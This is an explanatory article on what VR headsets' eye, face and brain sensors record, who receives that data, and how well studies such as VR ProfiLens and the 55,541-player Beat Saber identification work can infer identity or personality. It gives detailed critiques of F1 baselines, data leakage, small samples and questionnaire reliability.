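# Inferring personality and susceptibility to manipulation from eye, face and brain signals in virtual reality

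## What a VR headset measures and who receives the data

A virtual reality (VR) headset is a display worn over the eyes that redraws the scene whenever the head moves, so it has to track the wearer's movements. Early consumer headsets tracked the head and two hand controllers. Many recent ones also have small cameras pointed at the eyes, a few have cameras that cover the cheeks and mouth as well, and researchers and hobbyists sometimes add electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers have tried to use recordings like these to infer a person's identity, age, tension, tiredness and, more ambitiously, personality. If such inferences are sound, an advertiser or a fraudster could in principle use them to choose the approach most likely to work on a given person. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this idea than for others.

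### What the sensors record

A VR headset tracks the eyes by lighting them with small infrared lamps, whose light the wearer cannot see, and filming each eye with a camera. The pupil appears as a dark disc, and the lamps leave bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts while the reflections stay nearly still, so software can calculate the direction of gaze from the offset between them. A short calibration, in which the wearer looks at a few targets in known positions, fits the calculation to the individual eye. Many newer systems use neural networks trained on eye images for part of this work.

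*Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, a survey by Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues (2023), cites two measurements of the HTC Vive Pro Eye, a headset with a built-in eye tracker. The average error was 1.23 degrees in one and, after a correction for outliers, 1.08 degrees in the other. At a distance of two metres, that is about four centimetres, which is accurate enough to tell which of two faces somebody is looking at, though perhaps not which word on a distant sign. Accuracy fell significantly when participants wore glasses.

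Raw gaze data is a list of timestamped angles. Software sorts it into fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot, and saccades, which are the fast jumps between fixations. The simplest rule labels any eye movement above a set speed a saccade. This rule needs adjusting in a headset, because when a person turns their head while looking at one object, their eyes rotate the other way to stay on it and so move relative to the headset. Researchers commonly use the sorted data to measure things like how long fixations last or in what order the eye visits the objects in a room.

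The same camera images also show the width of the pupil. The pupil widens with mental effort and excitement, but it also responds strongly to brightness, so anyone interpreting its width has to know how bright the scene was. VR software has that information because it drew the scene. Bozkir and colleagues point out that eye-tracking data reveals sensitive attributes when somebody combines it with a record of what the person was looking at, and a VR app has that record for every moment of a session.

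A headset can also track the wearer's face. According to Meta, its Quest Pro headset, released in 2022, has five inward-facing infrared sensors, three for the eyes and upper face and two for the lower face. Software converts their images into values called blendshapes. Each value runs from zero to one and describes a single movement, such as lowering the left brow or dropping the jaw. Meta's developer guide, *Face Tracking in Movement SDK for OpenXR*, traces the categories to the Facial Action Coding System, which describes expressions by the muscle movements that produce them. An older version of the interface gave apps 63 values, according to Meta's *Discover the Power of Movement SDK with a New Sample on Github*. The values don't include labels for emotions. A smile is recorded as how far the lip corners are pulled and the cheeks raised, and deciding whether it shows pleasure or politeness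 takes a further inference, which can introduce errors of its own.

Headsets without face cameras can also output facial movement values. On the Quest 2, Quest 3 and Quest 3S, Meta estimates these values from the sound the microphone picks up. Meta's *Foster Meaningful Connections and Interactions with Audio To Expression* presents an improved version as a fix for avatars that look robotic when they talk. This method cannot detect a frown that makes no sound. The values have the same format whether they come from a camera or a microphone, so anyone who wants to infer something about a person from them first has to check which sensor produced them.

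Consumer headsets on sale in late 2026 do not include electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, so it comes as an add-on. *PiEEG XR* (El Abbassi and Rakhmatulin, 2026) describes a face mask for the Meta Quest that has eight recording electrodes and two reference electrodes and takes 250 samples a second. The software divides the signal into five frequency bands, from delta (0.5 to 4 cycles a second) to gamma (30 to 100), and applies fixed thresholds. It labels the wearer relaxed if the alpha band is strong and clearly above the beta band. If beta and gamma are both high, it labels the wearer focused and gives their avatar an intense or angry look.

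Electrodes on the face also pick up muscle activity, which can easily swamp the brain's signals and overlaps with the beta and gamma bands, on which the focus label depends. El Abbassi and Rakhmatulin's abstract describes the device as recording EMG (electromyography, the measurement of muscle signals), although the rest of the paper refers to EEG. In the clearest demonstration, according to *Quest 3 Accessory Makes Your VR Avatar Expressive Without Face Tracking*, Rakhmatulin trained the device to recognise his smile, a muscle movement. El Abbassi and Rakhmatulin acknowledge that the headset's display and radio can disturb the signal, and in their prototype a poor signal makes the avatar look sad. They also acknowledge that they have not checked the labels against how wearers actually felt.

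### Why headsets collect gaze and face data

Meta says the Quest Pro's eye tracking improves the image, lets users point with their eyes and makes avatars more natural. The stated reasons for building these cameras into headsets are unrelated to personality.

Eye tracking improves the image through foveated rendering. The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central patch, so software that tracks gaze can draw that patch sharply and save computing power on the rest. The space game No Man's Sky added this feature for headsets connected to a PC in September 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *With Steam Frame Looming, No Man's Sky Adds PC VR Eye-Tracked Foveated Rendering*), shortly before the games company Valve released its own eye-tracking headset. Eye tracking also lets the wearer select a button by looking at it and confirming the choice, for instance with a hand gesture.

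Avatars need the most data. In social VR, people meet as animated figures, and conversation is more natural when an avatar's eyes and mouth move with its owner's. *VRChat Gets Native Face Tracking Support In Open Beta* (Luna, 2026) reported on 23 October 2026 that VRChat, a popular social VR platform, had built face tracking into its test version. Until then, an avatar could natively show only gaze and eyelid movement, and anything more required a community-made app and extra configuration. The new version also sends facial movements to the other people present without using each avatar's limited data allowance, which should make expressions look more consistent to them.

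These uses differ in how much data has to leave the headset. Foveated rendering needs only the current gaze point, which is no longer useful a moment later. Pointing needs only the user's final choice. An expressive avatar has to send a continuous stream of the user's movements to other people, some of them strangers.

### Headsets and app access in late 2026

Eye cameras are much more common than face cameras (VR & AR Wiki, *Face tracking*), and some well-known headsets have neither. Meta's shop menu (2026) lists two Quest headsets, the Quest 3 and the Quest 3S, but an app that needs eye tracking on a Quest must run on the older Quest Pro, according to Meta's *Movement SDK for OpenXR*. In September 2026 Meta announced a successor with a different shape, the Meta VR Glasses, which will have both eye and face tracking and ship in spring 2027 for $1,300 (Heaney, 2026, *Meta VR Glasses Officially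 Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300*). Luna reports that outside developers will receive gaze data from the Glasses but no camera-based face data at launch, because Meta is keeping that data for its own features, such as photorealistic avatars. Some developers have objected, and Meta has put their request for access on its backlog.

Valve's Steam Frame went on sale in mid-September, according to VRChat's *Developer Update* (2026), and by early November Road to VR ranked it the fifth most-used headset on Steam, Valve's games platform. It has two eye cameras and no face tracking. According to Luna, the main headsets that give outside apps both gaze and camera-based face data are the Samsung Galaxy XR, the Quest Pro, the Pico 4 Pro and the Pico 4 Enterprise.

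| Headset | Eye cameras | Face cameras | What outside apps can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 3 and 3S | No | No | Facial movement values estimated from the microphone |
| Meta Quest Pro (older model) | Yes | Yes | Gaze direction and facial movement values, with permission |
| Meta VR Glasses (spring 2027) | Yes | Yes | Gaze direction; facial movement values from the microphone only |
| Apple Vision Pro | Yes | Yes | The item the wearer selects, without the gaze that led to it |
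| Samsung Galaxy XR | Yes | Yes | Gaze and facial movement data |
| Valve Steam Frame | Yes | No | Gaze, e.g. for foveated rendering |

Apple's rule is the strictest of these. According to the blog post *Eye Tracking in VR Headsets* (2026), the Vision Pro processes gaze on the device and passes an app only the final selection, and the software enforces this limit, so apps cannot request more. The post wrongly lists the Quest 3 as having an eye tracker, so its account of Apple deserves less weight than Meta's own notices do for Meta.

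According to Meta's notices, eye tracking on the Quest Pro is off by default, and the wearer has to switch it on for the headset and then again for each app. Meta states that images of the eyes never leave the headset, which deletes them after processing. Apps receive what Meta calls "abstracted gaze data", which gives the direction of gaze without the images. Processed measurements of gaze, facial movement or head position are called derived sensor data.

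Deleting the images protects the texture of the iris, which Bozkir and colleagues compare to a fingerprint, but it does much less to prevent profiling. Researchers who infer things about people from eye movements mostly use gaze positions, fixations and saccades, all of which an app can compute from the data it is allowed to have. Once the wearer agrees to share this data with an app, Meta says it does "not control how a third party app uses, stores, or shares" it, and Meta gives the same warning about facial expressions. Developers can lose access if they break Meta's data policy, but this penalty comes only after the violation. Meta may also receive recent gaze data in crash logs from headsets that organisations run in a shared mode. It deletes these logs within 90 days.

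Other makers give apps more than gaze direction. Magic Leap's rules for its augmented-reality headset, the Magic Leap 2, cover apps that send eye images or pupil sizes off the device. An app may therefore be able to draw inferences from the pupil on one headset but not on another.

### Who can get hold of the data

Permission settings cover apps, but apps are not the only possible recipients of the data. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper), examined 134 papers on the privacy of motion data from headsets, 100 of them published after August 2022. They group potential adversaries by the point at which each obtains the data. These adversaries don't need to break into anything, because the data reaches them through the device's ordinary operation.

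The company that makes the device or its operating system receives the data first. It has the best data and can decide whether any protection applies. The privacy policy quoted in Road to VR's *Here's What Meta Says About Camera Privacy on Quest & Quest Pro* covers, among other things, headset position, controller speed and estimated hand size. Ibragimov and colleagues see accountability as the main check on such a company, because its identity is public and it risks legal trouble and damage to its reputation.

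Apps and other users receive data in real time. Developers read it through the interfaces described above. Even without those interfaces, another user can record someone's avatar and use software to estimate the positions of its joints from the video. Such recordings may be short or taken from a bad angle, but the person recorded may never learn that they exist. A rule like Apple's, which withholds gaze data from apps, doesn't stop other users from watching how an avatar moves.

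Finally, anyone who obtains a recording later also receives data. Game replays, leaderboards, app logs and research datasets all preserve movements, and Ibragimov and colleagues mention one dataset that researchers assembled from the publicly uploaded recordings of about 105,000 users. People who download such a file get only the data it contains, perhaps at a reduced sampling rate, but they have unlimited time to study it and are hard to trace. Protections have to match the recipient. For example, altering the stream before it reaches an app doesn't change the device maker's copy.

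### What an inference can be about

Recipients can use the data for identification or profiling. Identification means working out which person, or which earlier recording, a signal belongs to. Showing that two anonymous accounts belong to the same player counts as identification, even if the player is never named. Profiling means inferring a person's attributes, such as age or personality, whether or not anyone knows who the person is. Meta's assurance that "eye tracking is not used to identify you" concerns only identification, so it could be true even if an app profiled its users.

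Profiling can target states, which are conditions such as fear or mental effort that last from seconds to hours, or traits, which are dispositions that stay fairly stable over years. Psychologists usually describe personality traits with the Big Five model (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and measure them by questionnaire. A headset session captures behaviour over minutes. Someone whose eyes dart around a virtual room may be anxious by temperament or may be reacting to losing a game. To infer a trait from such behaviour, a researcher has to assume that the session was typical of the person or collect enough sessions to find out.

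Ibragimov and colleagues classed 62 of the 134 papers as attack studies, meaning attempts to extract private information from motion data. Most of these, 49, are about identifying people, which they call recognition. Eight concern health and physiology, eight demographic attributes such as age and gender, seven cognitive and affective states, and three behaviour, intent and preference. These numbers add up to more than 62 because seven papers cover several subjects. Forty of the studies use head movement, 28 hand movement and 28 eye movement. Only one uses facial movement, which it combines with eye, head and hand movement.

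Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that recognition dominates because of its direct consequences for security. Convenience may also play a part, since every recording in an experiment already comes with a participant number, whereas mood or personality has to be measured separately. Ibragimov and colleagues also note that researchers can often use the same pipeline for recognition and for other inferences. For example, they can retrain a model that predicts identity to predict gender by changing the labels. This makes other inferences easy to attempt but not necessarily accurate, and a high score for recognising people is weak evidence that the same signals can be used to infer what those people are like.

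The review covers motion, so it leaves out EEG. Personality is neither one of its five categories nor one of its search terms, so the review may have missed studies of personality, and their absence from its counts proves little. It also has no category for susceptibility to persuasion. The closest is behaviour, intent and preference, which includes the intention to buy something and is the smallest of the five.

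Linking a signal to manipulation requires several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A signal may indicate a state, and states observed often enough may indicate a trait. A state or trait may be related to susceptibility, which is how much a given influence attempt changes a person's belief or action compared with no attempt. Someone who can estimate susceptibility may adapt a message to it, either in advance from a stored profile or live in response to the person's signals. Influence adapted this way may or may not be manipulation.

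## How a profiling model is built and how to read its accuracy

Researchers usually use machine learning to test whether a signal reveals something about a person. They record people whose attributes they already know, train a model on some of the recordings, and count how often it is right about the rest. Standard software automates most of this process. The resulting score is harder to interpret, because 90% accuracy can be strong evidence or roughly what anyone would get by giving the same answer every time.

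In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) tried to infer 29 attributes, several of them psychological, from four kinds of headset data. They published their full score tables and how participants answered each question, so readers can compare the scores with simple alternatives.

### From recording to prediction

The researchers first recorded twenty people aged 20 to 40 using ten popular apps on a Quest Pro headset. The apps came from SteamVR, Valve's platform for VR on a PC, and included VRChat, a military flight simulator and Beat Saber, in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. Participants used each app with controllers and then with bare hands, which took three to four hours per person. The researchers modified ALVR, an open-source program that runs PC apps on a standalone headset, so that it saved the data it received. They kept four streams of derived sensor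 data, with no camera images: body motion (the headset and controllers), hand joints, gaze, and facial movement values. They sorted the apps into seven groups by activity: social, flight, shooting, archery, rhythm, handling objects, and "knuckle-walking", in which the player moves by swinging the arms like a gorilla.

Jarin and colleagues next cut the recordings into one-second windows, because most simple models need inputs of a fixed size. Each person gave five to six minutes of each stream per app, so each app yields about 300 windows per person and about 6,000 for the whole group. Short windows produce plenty of examples, but they miss patterns that take longer than a second, such as how often somebody glances back at another avatar's face.

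The researchers then converted each one-second window into a list of numbers, called features, by computing the maximum, minimum, mean, standard deviation and median of every reading. The face stream has 64 readings, which gives 320 features. Body motion gives 165 and the hands 1,820. They report 46 for gaze, although their description (seven readings for each eye, five statistics each) comes to 70. These statistics discard the order of events but preserve the wearer's physical measurements very well, since the headset's maximum height in a window is close to the wearer's standing height.

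The researchers also need ground truth, the answers the model should reproduce. Here it came mostly from a survey of 48 attributes. The researchers dropped attributes that too many participants left blank, such as political orientation, which only half answered. They also dropped those on which everyone who replied gave the same answer. All 20 participants had a graduate education in computer science or electrical engineering, so education was useless as a target. Finally, they dropped attributes that correlated too closely with another, such as conscientiousness. They turned most of the remaining 29 into a choice between two classes, such as introvert or extrovert.

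Each window is labelled with the survey answer of the participant it came from. This matters most for stress, because the survey recorded only whether participants had felt stressed during the study. If a participant said yes, all their windows are labelled as stressed, including those recorded while they moved chess pieces in Tabletop Simulator. Stress is a temporary state, but the labels don't show when participants felt it, so the model has to learn which people reported it.

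Jarin and colleagues tried four types of classifier and kept two that performed well. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the data, and combines their predictions by vote. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The researchers trained a separate model for each attribute, sensor and app group.

The researchers ran five rounds, each time training on about 16 people and testing on the other four, so that each participant was tested once. They then averaged the results. Because nobody was in both the training and test groups in the same round, this is a participant-separated test. It matches the threat they had in mind, in which a developer collects labelled data from some users and then profiles new ones from their sensor data alone.

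### What the models scored

The results are F1 scores, computed over one-second windows. For a given answer, say "organised", let TP be the windows the model correctly labels organised, FP those it wrongly labels organised, and FN the organised ones it misses. Then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

A perfect model scores 1, which Jarin and colleagues report as 100. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the seven app groups for the attributes closest to psychology.

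| Attribute | Body motion | Face | Hands | Gaze | Body and face | Body, face and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress during the study | 81–90 | 82–94 | 72–90 | 46–69 | 84–95 | 84–93 |
| Organised or unorganised | 70–95 | 76–97 | 67–90 | 48–66 | 74–95 | 47–99 |
| Introvert or extrovert | 45–65 | 56–70 | 52–74 | 45–70 | 56–75 | 53–72 |
| Openness | 62–71 | 73–84 | 61–84 | 36–62 | 72–84 | 70–84 |
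| Emotional stability | 53–78 | 65–86 | 66–77 | 25–64 | 75–88 | 75–88 |
| Anxiety | 65–87 | 65–82 | 54–82 | 51–66 | 63–83 | 66–79 |

Stress and being organised have the highest scores, and introversion scores poorly with every sensor. Gaze alone is clearly the weakest stream. Jarin and colleagues say that adding it to body motion and face raises scores by only 2 to 5% in some groups, and even that seems to overstate the gain for the psychological attributes. Averaged over the seven app groups, the stress score is 88.6 with or without gaze. Adding gaze lowers the average introversion score from 68.6 to 63.6, and the score falls in all seven groups.

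One row of the combined table is probably a mistake. For physical fitness, the scores for body, face and gaze together are identical to those for gaze alone in all seven groups, although body and face without gaze scored 76 to 95. This possible error doesn't affect the psychological attributes, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single cell.

The weak gaze result in *VR ProfiLens* also conflicts with another study. In *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues (2023) inferred identity, age and gender. They found that profiling worked better in virtual than in augmented reality and attributed this mainly to the eye sensors. The features may explain part of the disagreement. *VR ProfiLens* used five summary statistics of eye position and rotation per second, which do not directly describe fixations or saccades, and it did not include pupil size. Its scores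 show that this summary of gaze carried little information about these 20 people, but they do not establish that gaze in general carries little.

### What a guess would score

Sixteen of the 20 participants called themselves organised. A model that ignores the sensors and always answers "organised" is therefore right 80% of the time. Its F1 for that answer is even higher, at 32/36 or 0.89, because it has 16 true positives, 4 false positives and no false negatives. In general, if a share *b* of people give an answer, always guessing it yields an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which approaches 1 as *b* approaches 1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton et al., 2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by calling every case positive.

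F1 behaves like this because its formula has no term for true negatives, the cases a model correctly leaves unflagged. A common remedy is macro-F1, which computes F1 separately for each answer and averages the two. The constant guess scores 0 on "unorganised", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. The next table applies both measures to the answers in *VR ProfiLens*, leaving out people who did not reply.

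| Attribute | Answers | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner answer | F1 for that answer | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress during the study | 13 yes, 4 no | 76% | 87 | 43 |
| Organised or unorganised | 16 organised, 4 unorganised | 80% | 89 | 44 |
| Openness | 12 open, 8 neutral | 60% | 75 | 38 |
| Anxiety | 11 no, 9 yes | 55% | 71 | 35 |
| Introvert or extrovert | 10 extrovert, 9 introvert | 53% | 69 | 34 |
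| Emotional stability | 10 stable, 9 unstable | 53% | 69 | 34 |

Jarin and colleagues give no such baseline and do not say which version of F1 they used, and the interpretation of their results depends on the version. If they computed F1 only for the more common answer, body motion scores higher than the constant guess on being organised in three of seven app groups, higher on stress by about three points at best, and lower on introversion in every group. If they used macro-F1, the scores for stress and being organised are far above guessing.

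The gaze models scored only 48 to 66, which suggests that the study used macro-F1 or another score that corrects for imbalanced classes. Tree-based models trained on data that are four-fifths "organised" tend to predict "organised" when the features are uninformative, and they would score in the eighties on that class alone. The higher scores from body motion and face therefore probably reflect something in the data, but it may not be organisation, because the "unorganised" class consists of only four people.

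*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models used as judges, notes that macro-F1 still depends on how common each answer is, and that when one answer is rare, a few errors on the majority answer can shift the score drastically. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) similarly notes that the average can move in ways that are hard to trace when the mix of classes changes. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct answers within each class, so always guessing the same one of two classes scores 50%, whatever the mix.

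This also makes fixed grades for F1 less reliable. Jarin and colleagues treat an F1 of 50 to 70 as a moderate privacy risk and 80 or more as a high one. If F1 is calculated only for the more common answer, always guessing the same answer about an evenly split attribute scores 67 and would count as a moderate risk, while the constant guess about organisation would count as a high one.

### Leakage

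A score far above the baseline can be worthless if information about the test cases has slipped into training, a problem called leakage. For headset data, the most important kind of leakage occurs when clips of the same person are in both the training and test sets.

If researchers split the 6,000 windows from one app at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, almost every test window will have neighbours in the training set from the same person, a second earlier or later, with the same height, arm length and resting face. A flexible model can recognise the person and repeat their label from training. It could score close to 100% on "organised" even if the researchers had assigned the labels by tossing a coin for each participant. VR data is prone to this failure because body measurements and movement habits distinguish people so well.

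Saeb, Lonini and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in medicine with *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017). *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compared splitting by record with splitting by patient on data from people with Parkinson's disease. With voice recordings, splitting by record overstated AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The error was worse in a remote monitoring task, where a model that appeared to have modest skill did no better on new patients than predicting the average for everybody, because it had largely learned to identify the patients it was trained on.

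EEG is vulnerable to the same problem. Researchers often use overlapping windows, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical work, warns that a random split then puts nearly identical stretches of signal in both the training and test sets, including that person's distinctive frequency pattern. The guide suggests two warning signs: scores drop sharply when the data are split by person, or the features predict the participant's identity.

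Separating participants isn't always the right test, though. According to Saeb and colleagues, the test data should relate to the training data in the same way that the data in the intended use will. A headset maker that wants to detect tiredness in an owner whose past sessions it already holds can reasonably train on those sessions, provided it tests on later sessions and not on neighbouring seconds of the same one. A developer profiling strangers needs a participant-separated test, which *VR ProfiLens* used.

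Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Kapoor and Narayanan, who traced failures to reproduce results in many sciences to leakage. The taxonomy includes choosing features or rescaling the data with the test cases included. With 1,820 hand features and 20 people, some features will by chance correlate with whatever is being predicted. If a researcher picks those features using all 20 people and only then separates training from test data, the chance correlations inflate the score. Choosing the best of several types of model on the test results adds a milder version of the same bias. Jarin and colleagues chose their classifiers "based on performance" after an initial analysis and do not describe keeping separate participants for that choice.

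Testing a model on people it was not trained on does not remove confounding, in which the model predicts an attribute from something else that happens to go with it. Little warned about this in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues. Confounds arise easily in small groups. The chance that four people drawn at random from the 11 men and nine women in *VR ProfiLens* are all of one gender is about 9%, and gender is only one of many things they could share. If the four unorganised participants all happened to be short, a model that measures height would appear to detect disorganisation.

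For stress, some evidence goes against this explanation. The models that did well relied mostly on how the head and controllers rotated and moved back and forth, and much less on fixed body measurements. Experience with VR is a likelier confound. Nine of the 20 participants had never used VR before the study, and newcomers might both move hesitantly and report stress, so a model could score well by detecting inexperience.

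### Twenty people

Jarin and colleagues list their small number of participants as a limitation, and explain that few people will spend several hours on ten apps and a survey. They add that each user contributes many samples. Those samples give the model more training data, but they do little to show how it would perform on somebody new.

Suppose a model gets 15 of 20 people right. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 53% to 89%, so the model might be close to guessing or it might be excellent. Suppose accuracy is instead counted over windows, and 4,500 of 6,000 are right. Treating the windows as independent gives an interval of about 74% to 76%, which is too narrow because windows from the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

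Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With *N* windows in total, *m* windows per person, and a correlation ρ between the correctness of two windows from the same person, the effective sample size is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The 6,000 windows are equivalent to 20 independent ones if ρ is 1, and to about 40 if ρ is 0.5. For a personality label, ρ is likely to be high, because the label is the same in all of a person's windows and their body and habits hardly change from one window to the next.

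Per-window accuracy also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain, because a real profiler would watch for a few minutes and combine the guesses. If a model is right in 60% of each person's windows, a majority vote over five minutes classifies nearly everyone correctly. If it is always right about 60% of people and always wrong about the rest, voting doesn't help. Both models score 60% per window, so studies should also report results per person.

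The testing method also causes problems when one answer is rare. With four unorganised people and five rounds, at least one round has no unorganised person to test on, and the F1 for that answer in that round is undefined or set by convention. When answers are evenly split, the method can push scores below chance. For example, holding out two introverts leaves extroverts in the majority among the rest, so a model with nothing else to go on will lean towards "extrovert" and get the held-out people wrong. This may be part of why gaze scored 25 and 26 on emotional stability in two app groups, far below a coin toss, and scores can presumably rise by accident too.

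Some high scores are to be expected by chance because there are so many scores. Four sensor streams, seven app groups and 29 attributes make 812, before any combinations. If someone guesses an evenly split attribute for 20 people by tossing a coin, the chance of getting 15 or more right is about 2%, so 812 attempts would produce around 17 such results by chance alone. High scores for stress in all seven app groups are not independent replications, because the same people took part each time and a coincidence about them would recur in every app.

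A permutation test can show how much chance contributes to a model's score. The researcher shuffles the answers among the participants to remove any true link, then repeats the whole procedure many times and checks how often the shuffled data match the real score. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) argues that every repetition must include steps researchers tend to do once and reuse, such as dividing people into rounds and selecting a model. Otherwise the comparison makes the real result look better than it should.

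Small groups are normal in this kind of work. The same paper cites a review of 65 studies that inferred people's condition from smartphone data, where the median study had 52 participants. If a model tested on 52 people is correct 75% of the time, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 85%. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of medical models, estimates the uncertainty at about ten points either way for around 100 cases, and notes that the spread between testing rounds understates it. Measuring an accuracy of 75% to within five points takes nearly 300 people.

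### What an accuracy means as a correlation

Psychologists usually report how strongly two measurements are related as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Machine-learning papers often split people at the median, say into more and less extraverted halves, and report the percentage classified correctly. A short formula connects the correlation to this percentage and helps readers spot implausible claims.

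Assume that the model's prediction and the questionnaire score are jointly normal, meaning roughly that plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud, densest in the middle. Split both at their medians. A classical result, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) presents as Sheppard's theorem, gives the probability that both are above the middle as 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. The probability that both are below is the same. The classification is correct in either case, so

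accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Correlation *r* | Accuracy at a median split |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which had a correlation of 0.40 in data from 1896. A father of above-average height therefore had a son of above-average height 63% of the time.

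A correlation of 0.3 between a sensor signal and a personality score would interest many psychologists, but it would place people in the correct half of the scores only 60% of the time. An accuracy of 85% implies a correlation of about 0.89, much higher than that between the heights of fathers and sons. Readers told that a model detects extraversion with 85% accuracy from a few minutes of eye movements should ask about the baseline, how the data were split and the number of people before concluding that eye movements reveal extraversion.

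The formula holds only for median splits. Some studies exclude people with middling scores and compare only the extremes, which is easier. With the same correlation of 0.3, classifying only the top and bottom thirds gives about 63% accuracy, but a profiler used on ordinary users can't exclude the middle third.

Questionnaire noise also limits a model's accuracy. People answer the same questions somewhat differently from one week to the next, misread items, or present themselves a little better than they are. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is error, which a model that reads the trait itself cannot predict, so the highest correlation it can reach with the questionnaire is the square root of the reliability. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) examined the same limit in attempts to predict behaviour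 from the brain, in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*.

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a model's predictions can correlate with its scores at no more than 0.89, which corresponds to 85% accuracy when people are split at the median. Even a perfect measure of true extraversion would put about 15% of people, mostly those near the middle, in a different half from the questionnaire. With a reliability of 0.6, the maximum accuracy drops to 78%. A short survey item is generally less reliable than a long questionnaire, so the maximum for a self-description such as "introvert" or "organised" is probably fairly low.

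A score above the ceiling in a large sample therefore needs another explanation. The cause may be leakage, or the model may have learned something else that affects people's answers, such as their mood on the day. Noise in the answers also makes the observed correlation slightly lower than the correlation with the trait itself, which is what somebody trying to influence a person would care about. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the correlation with the trait. With a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.34, and the accuracy at a median split rises from 60% to 61%.

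## Identity, age, gender and body measurements

Headset data can be used to identify people and roughly estimate their body measurements more reliably than to infer anything about their minds. One reason is that the headset and controllers come close to measuring height and reach directly. Researchers can also check height with a tape measure, whereas personality scores come from questionnaires that have their own errors. If a method estimates height or age poorly, a claim that it can infer extraversion needs unusually good evidence.

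### Recognising one player among 55,541

The best-known result comes from *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which used recordings of 55,541 people in over 40 countries. The recordings came from BeatLeader, a leaderboard for the rhythm game Beat Saber. Players who submit a score also upload their head and hand movements so that others can check the score. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026), Ibragimov and Ragan still call this the largest study of its kind.

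For each block a player sliced, the researchers summarised head and hand movements in the second before and the second after the cut. They added 22 details about the block and the cut, such as its angle and speed. Each player contributed 150 of these two-second samples, or five minutes of training data. A single model for all players would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so the researchers trained ten models on about 5,500 players each, then ten more with the players regrouped. Both sets tend to score the right player highly but differ on the wrong ones, so combining their scores raises accuracy. Five more models distinguished players whom the others often confused.

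The test recordings came from separate sessions, nearly always on different days. The system picked the right player 48% of the time from two seconds of movement, 73% from ten seconds, 93% from a minute and 94% from 100 seconds. A random guess would be right 0.0018% of the time. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that identification scores mean little without the number of candidates, since 50% accuracy is remarkable among 55,000 people but no better than chance between two.

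Height and arm length partly explain how the model identifies people. Nair and colleagues estimate that eight features measuring height and reach supply about 12 of the roughly 16 bits of information needed to single out one person among 55,541. Twelve bits are enough to tell apart some 4,000 people, so the rest has to come from how people move. Overall, they attribute 23% of the model's information to fixed body measurements and 74% to movement. Practice also makes people easier to recognise. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings and was much lower for those with five or fewer.

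The task was easier than identifying people in practice because every test player was already among the candidates. A real system would also have to detect when someone is not in its files. All the recordings came from one game, in which everyone makes the same few movements thousands of times.

### Other sessions, months and apps

Later work has tested less repetitive activities over longer periods. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) recorded 183 people in weekly VR classes of about 30 minutes over eight weeks. The model received only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands, which leaves out height. The researchers also converted every recording to the same frame rate, so that the model could not recognise people by their computers.

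| Training and test data | Movement tested | Accuracy (guessing: 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of the same sessions | About 5 minutes | 72% |
| Different parts of the same sessions | About 5 minutes from each of 8 sessions | 100% |
| First six weeks, then last two | About 5 minutes | 49% |
| First six weeks, then last two | Two sessions of about 25 minutes | 78% |

Studies that train and test on the same session therefore overstate how well a system would recognise somebody who comes back later. Recognition also becomes less accurate over time. Miller and colleagues trained a model on one week and tested it on another. The estimated probability that it ranked the right person above a randomly chosen other person fell from 86% after one week to 74% after seven, where 50% is chance. An earlier study they cite found changes in behaviour and lower accuracy after 7 to 18 months, but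 no effect of delay over hours or days.

Continued training on new data can slow the decline. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) describes a study of 15 people playing a commercial game over eight weeks, in which continued training made recognition more stable. The paper itself tests whether somebody monitoring the network could identify a user from the amount of data the headset sends, without seeing any movements. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) compares models on 71 people who played the adventure game Half-Life: Alyx for about 45 minutes on each of two days. They played different chapters, which makes the test harder.

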